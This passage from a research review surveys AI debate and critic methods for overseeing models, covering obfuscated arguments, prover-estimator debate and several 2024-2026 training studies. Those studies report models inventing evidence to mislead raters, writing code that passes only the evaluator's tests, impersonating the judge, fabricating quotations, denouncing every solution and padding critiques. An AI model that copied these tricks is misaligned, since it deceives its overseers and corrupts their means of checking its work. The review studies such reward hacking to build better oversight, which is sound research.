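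Their simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast mathematical test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, and argues as follows:

1. It has no prime factor below some number X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would need to know something about the factors to say which. In the earlier game of counting primes, he could count each half of the range and dispute the wrong one, but here he has to guess. If one half is wrong at each split, his chance of guessing correctly 30 times in a row is about one in a billion. He will almost certainly end up disputing a small range that contains no factor, and the judge will side with Alice.

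Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, since Bob could explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They worry more about arguments that look ordinary. Their debaters built obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, including ones about icebergs and a train on a circular track.

To defend an answer, a dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues as if the claim were true, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this with other claims. If the answer is wrong, the argument soon rests on several false claims, but the debater may not know which claims are false.

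An honest argument can look the same as a dishonest one. It may also be long, and one mistake could ruin it. A dishonest critic can then say that it contains an error somewhere, without naming one. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it probably isn't.

A judge can't establish that a long argument is sound by checking a few of its steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them is wrong. If the judge checks 20 random steps and finds them all correct, that chance falls only to about 49.5%. To have a 90% chance of finding the error if there is one, the judge would have to check 900 steps.

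Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. An expert may rightly be 90% sure of an answer from long experience, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. If such an expert is the critic, a confident evaluator will hear a correct objection but have no particular reason to change the verdict.

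### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of true and false claims is. This also gives a probability for each claim.
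3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim, until they reach a question that a human can answer.

At each stage, Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong. The larger the error, the more she gains. Bob's score is the reverse of hers.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each part a 75% chance of being true and still say the whole claim is certainly false, because he is sure one part is wrong. Alice picks a part and says 75% is too low. In the simplest case, where the human answers at once, she gains 0.25 if the part is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. The part is true three times in four, so on average she gains nothing. To beat Bob, she would have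 to know more than he does about which part is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If Alice is honest, can answer every smaller question and has a suitably stable argument, she can get a good score whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob can hold down her average score with computing power comparable to hers, even if her argument is obfuscated. A developer could therefore use Alice's average score in training as a sign of whether her answers are correct.

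An argument is "stable" if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More precisely, it is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. A chain of 100 steps that all have to be right has ρ = 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong every time, because a different step might fail in each case.

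An argument from many separate pieces of evidence is much more stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. They would lose their majority only if at least a quarter of them were wrong, which gives ρ = 4. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of this is at most 4%, even if the studies tend to be wrong together. Similarly, a programmer could support code with many overlapping tests, so that the case for it still holds even if Bob doubts any one of them.

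If no stable argument exists, Alice will tend to lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol provides no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The protocol handles obfuscation by rejecting some correct answers, which does less harm in training than accepting wrong ones. But requiring stable arguments could rule out much of mathematics and programming, where a conclusion often depends on every step.

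The method may also require a lot of computation. The amount Bob needs includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten, so Alice can make only a few claims at a time. The guarantees are mathematical results about idealised debaters. The first version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the paper's authors found. The July 2026 version corrects it with a new definition of stability.

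The proof also treats the human's answers to the final questions as true. It protects against flaws that the debaters can't find, but not against a human who is confidently wrong about a simple question. If the debate ends by asking whether 91 is prime and the human is wrongly sure that it is, Alice earns points for predicting that answer.

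## Whether the benefit lasts when models are trained against the critic

Most experiments so far gave the critic a fixed set of answers to attack, so they can't test the sceptics' prediction that training will leave the errors that both the critic and the evaluator miss. Suppose a critic of file-handling code always tries a neighbouring folder such as /safedir-old. A model trained against that critic may learn to write code that is safe in every respect, or it may only learn to block neighbouring folders and overlook a link inside /safedir that leads to a file elsewhere. The critic would get the same score on the model's old answers in both cases. A developer has to train a model against the critic and count the remaining errors to tell the two cases apart.

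### What people accept after training

The best-known evidence that training can make errors harder to catch is Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which did not use a critic. One small model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. The rewards stood in for human approval and came from reward models for the story questions and from the two easiest benchmark tests for the programs. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

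Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and reward | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
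| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people also accepted more wrong answers to the story questions with 100% confidence. The confidence ratings are rough because the pay scheme discouraged people from saying 50%. Still, a system that rechecked only the labels people were unsure about would probably have missed more errors after training than before.

The story model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the simple tests that people wrote for them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

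Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the story experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward models never saw the stories at all. Under those conditions, a model can raise its score only by sounding convincing. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with full stories, a newer base model and room to reason. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

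The rerun doesn't show that the missing text caused the hacking. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but cut the stories again, the hacking still didn't appear, though the model learned little. They also didn't repeat the human part of the study. The programming set-up had milder faults, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that cutting text is common in training software, and that hiding the story imitates raters who have no time to read it.

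The people in the study had the story, so they really were worse at judging those trained models. It is unclear how often ordinary training would produce such models.

### Training with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct test of training against a critic, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed the same throughout. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, so the researchers could measure accuracy with an answer key that the training didn't use.

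They compared three set-ups:

1. **Answer only.** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
2. **Answer and critique.** Bob, played by the same model, criticises the solution before the judge decides.
3. **Answer, critique and rebuttal.** Alice replies to Bob before the judge decides.

The judge votes eight times. If six votes accept the answer, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The model learns from both roles at once.

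To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)),

where *TP* counts right answers accepted, *TN* wrong answers rejected, *FP* wrong answers accepted and *FN* right answers rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its score is about 0.58. If it later accepts 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones, its score falls to about 0.24. Alice's average reward would meanwhile rise from 0.80 to 0.96, although her answers are no better.

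When Alice was trained without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge became steadily less reliable, and Alice's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the answer only | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the answer and a critique | 74.7% |
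| The answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The two-point gain is small and is based on three runs without a critic and four with one. It probably matters more that accuracy stayed at its peak with the critic, because on tasks without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

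Gentler training may explain part of this stability. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

The critic, Bob, also changed what Alice learned. Without him, she began inserting comments posing as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice stopped impersonating anyone, though she still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed.

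Kenton and colleagues suggest that learning to fool a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics, in part because a trick like impersonation can work on almost any question, while a mathematical method works on only a few. If so, a model trained on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could learn to fool it on many others.

Two simpler remedies failed. Having the judge compare two solutions led to faster hacking than having it judge one, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy.

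### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving the problems itself. Its reliability held up worst when it read only the answer, better with a critique, and best with a critique and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been under the normal judge with a critique alone. The rebuttal did not help under the normal judge, much as later rounds rarely changed verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' debates without training.

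The arguments were often poor. Bob routinely made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely said that she had misread the problem, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, she used capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it had both sides, which may be why the rebuttal helped.

Rewards also outweighed instructions. One prompt told Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, because he earned more reward when the judge rejected the answer. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she too learned to ignore the instruction, and solved the problems.

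In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post about the experiment. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, a critic would probably learn to fool the judge by default.

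### A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth

Bob's usual reward encourages him to attack right answers. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues removed that incentive. They kept Alice's model fixed and trained only Bob, this time using the answer key to compute one of two rewards. The first rewarded Bob when his own verdict on the solution was correct. The second rewarded him when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading what he wrote, so he had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones.

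Bob learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well under the first reward, but improved only slowly under the second. This experiment separates the ability to see an error from the ability to get an evaluator to act on it more clearly than most do. However, the scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, and Kenton and colleagues did not study the critiques in detail.

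They suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too stubborn, and leave finding the cause to later work. The two problems would affect a critic's learning differently.

Suppose the judge is noisy, and a good critique raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 60%. It would take roughly 200 votes on a good critique and 200 on a poor one to clearly distinguish the difference from chance. Learning would be slow, but more votes would speed it up.

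Now suppose the judge is confident that a wrong answer is right, and none of Bob's eight critiques sways it. Each critique earns 0, so the average is also 0. If training compares each reward with the group's average, the critic would learn nothing from these critiques, however many votes the judge cast. It would learn mainly from cases in which the judge is unsure, and least from the judge's most confident errors.

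This second explanation would weaken the case for using critics against confident errors, but nobody has confirmed it. A developer could test it by showing the judge the same critique many times. Varying verdicts would suggest noise, but if the judge gave the same wrong verdict every time, it would more likely have a persistent error that the critique doesn't correct.

The task may also have been harder than just checking the reasoning. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. A judge that accepted Bob's objection might still have had to solve the problem itself.

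### Better answers from worse verdicts

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, though less than with an answer key. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

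The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a fault. In the longer version, it sometimes agreed with the proposer at first and then denounced the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as strong as the debaters.

Accuracy can rise under such a judge because training compares answers with one another. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If its mistakes are random, the learning signal from the first section is *J* = 1 − 0.1 − 0.7 = 0.2, which is weak but still favours right answers. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, *J* would be zero and the proposer would learn nothing.

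The same critic can be acceptable for training a model and useless for correcting labels. The Google DeepMind team keeps only Alice's first answer after training, and accepts that Bob may lie as long as her answers improve. A developer who wants to correct an answer key needs the verdicts to be right, and a judge that rejects 70% of correct answers would introduce many errors.

Wells and colleagues blame their set-up, in which the critic speaks last and always earns more by objecting. They propose having both sides make their final statements at the same time, or imposing a large penalty for critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious. They haven't shown that either change works. They ran each set-up only once, and they put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

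Kenton and colleagues think their results differed partly because their problems were harder. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, so the judge's verdicts may have had little room to improve.

### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Training a critic alongside the answering model takes a lot of compute and gives the critic time to learn tricks. A fixed critic would be simpler, but the evidence conflicts on whether it is enough. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic.

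Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) suggests the opposite. The researchers simulated training by sampling 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and working out which solutions would win if each side chose its best attempt from several. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and no critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding a critic reversed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference.

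The two results may be compatible. In Arcadia Alignment's method, the proposer can only choose among answers it would have written anyway, whereas a proposer in a long training run could discover new kinds of answer that a fixed critic fails to attack. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments and doesn't consider the matter settled. It also found that a rebuttal helped with programs and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

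### Rewards that spoil critics

A critic can learn to game its reward even without an opponent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers, criticise them and choose the better one. At first, they rewarded a model for covering the points in a critique written by a person. The model learned to produce far too many criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

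Suppose the person listed four flaws. A critic that lists 40, including all four, has perfect coverage, or recall, but only 10% of its criticisms match, so its F1 score is about 18%. A critic that lists four flaws and gets three of them right scores 75%. Wang and colleagues therefore switched to F1 and counted only the main points. Late in training, the model also learned to inflate its F1 score by repeating the same criticism, so they told the scoring model to check for repetition.

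Rewarding only the final choice has a different weakness, because a model choosing between two answers can guess right half the time. Wang and colleagues found that about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. Their reward is 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right one, with a bonus if the right choice comes with a critique that matches the person's main points, so a critic can't earn the bonus with plausible criticism that leads to the wrong choice.

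Human critiques are expensive, so another model was trained to predict the score and repeatedly updated as the critic changed. A version that wasn't updated became less accurate as training went on.

Rewarding coverage causes similar problems when the model being trained writes answers instead of critiques. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes how answers can score highly on a checklist while containing a lot of poor material, and adds a reward for precision to counter this. A developer can also directly adjust how readily a critic rejects an answer when unsure. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) reports doing this with a small Qwen model by changing the relative rewards for correctly judging right and wrong answers.

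Rewards also need to be balanced when a model revises its own answers after criticism. Xu and colleagues set only a small penalty for keeping a wrong answer, because a large one would teach the model to revise blindly. If a question has two options and the model's first answer has a chance *p* of being right, their rewards give changing the answer an expected value of 1 − 2*p* and keeping it an expected value of 0.6*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*). The model gains by changing only if *p* is below about 41%. If the penalty were 1 instead of 0.1, that threshold would rise to about 56%, so the model would abandon some answers that were probably right.

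Shao and colleagues found that their proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate critic easily found flaws. So they had the model review each of its proofs, and weighted the proof 0.76 and the review 0.24 in the reward. A model that writes a worthless proof gets 0.24 if it reviews the proof accurately and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. It gets the highest reward by finding the flaws and fixing them before submitting. They also kept retraining the critic on new proofs that were hard for it to judge, so that it could keep up as the proofs improved.

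### Human evaluators and the finished model

None of these studies trained one model with critique and another without, and then had people judge the answers of both. Kenton and colleagues trained both kinds of model, as did Wells and colleagues, but both teams used models as judges and measured accuracy with answer keys. Wen and colleagues measured which answers people accept, but did not train with a critic. Mathematicians found that Shao and colleagues' finished model had fully solved 11 of 12 problems from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, but there was no matching model trained without the critic.

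The missing experiment could produce a mixed result. A model trained against a critic may make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are those the critic failed to expose, and they may be more convincing. Suppose a model trained without a critic gives 200 wrong answers in 1,000 and people accept half of them, while one trained with a critic gives 120 and people accept 70%. People would accept 84 wrong answers from the second model instead of 100, even though they were worse at spotting them. Researchers would have to report both the number and the share of wrong answers people accepted, along with how confident people were in the answers they accepted.

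Such a test would be hardest to run on research or policy questions, which have no answer key. The Google DeepMind team suggests using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of an answer key. That would reveal some of the errors the training judge misses, but confident errors that both models share would still be counted as correct.
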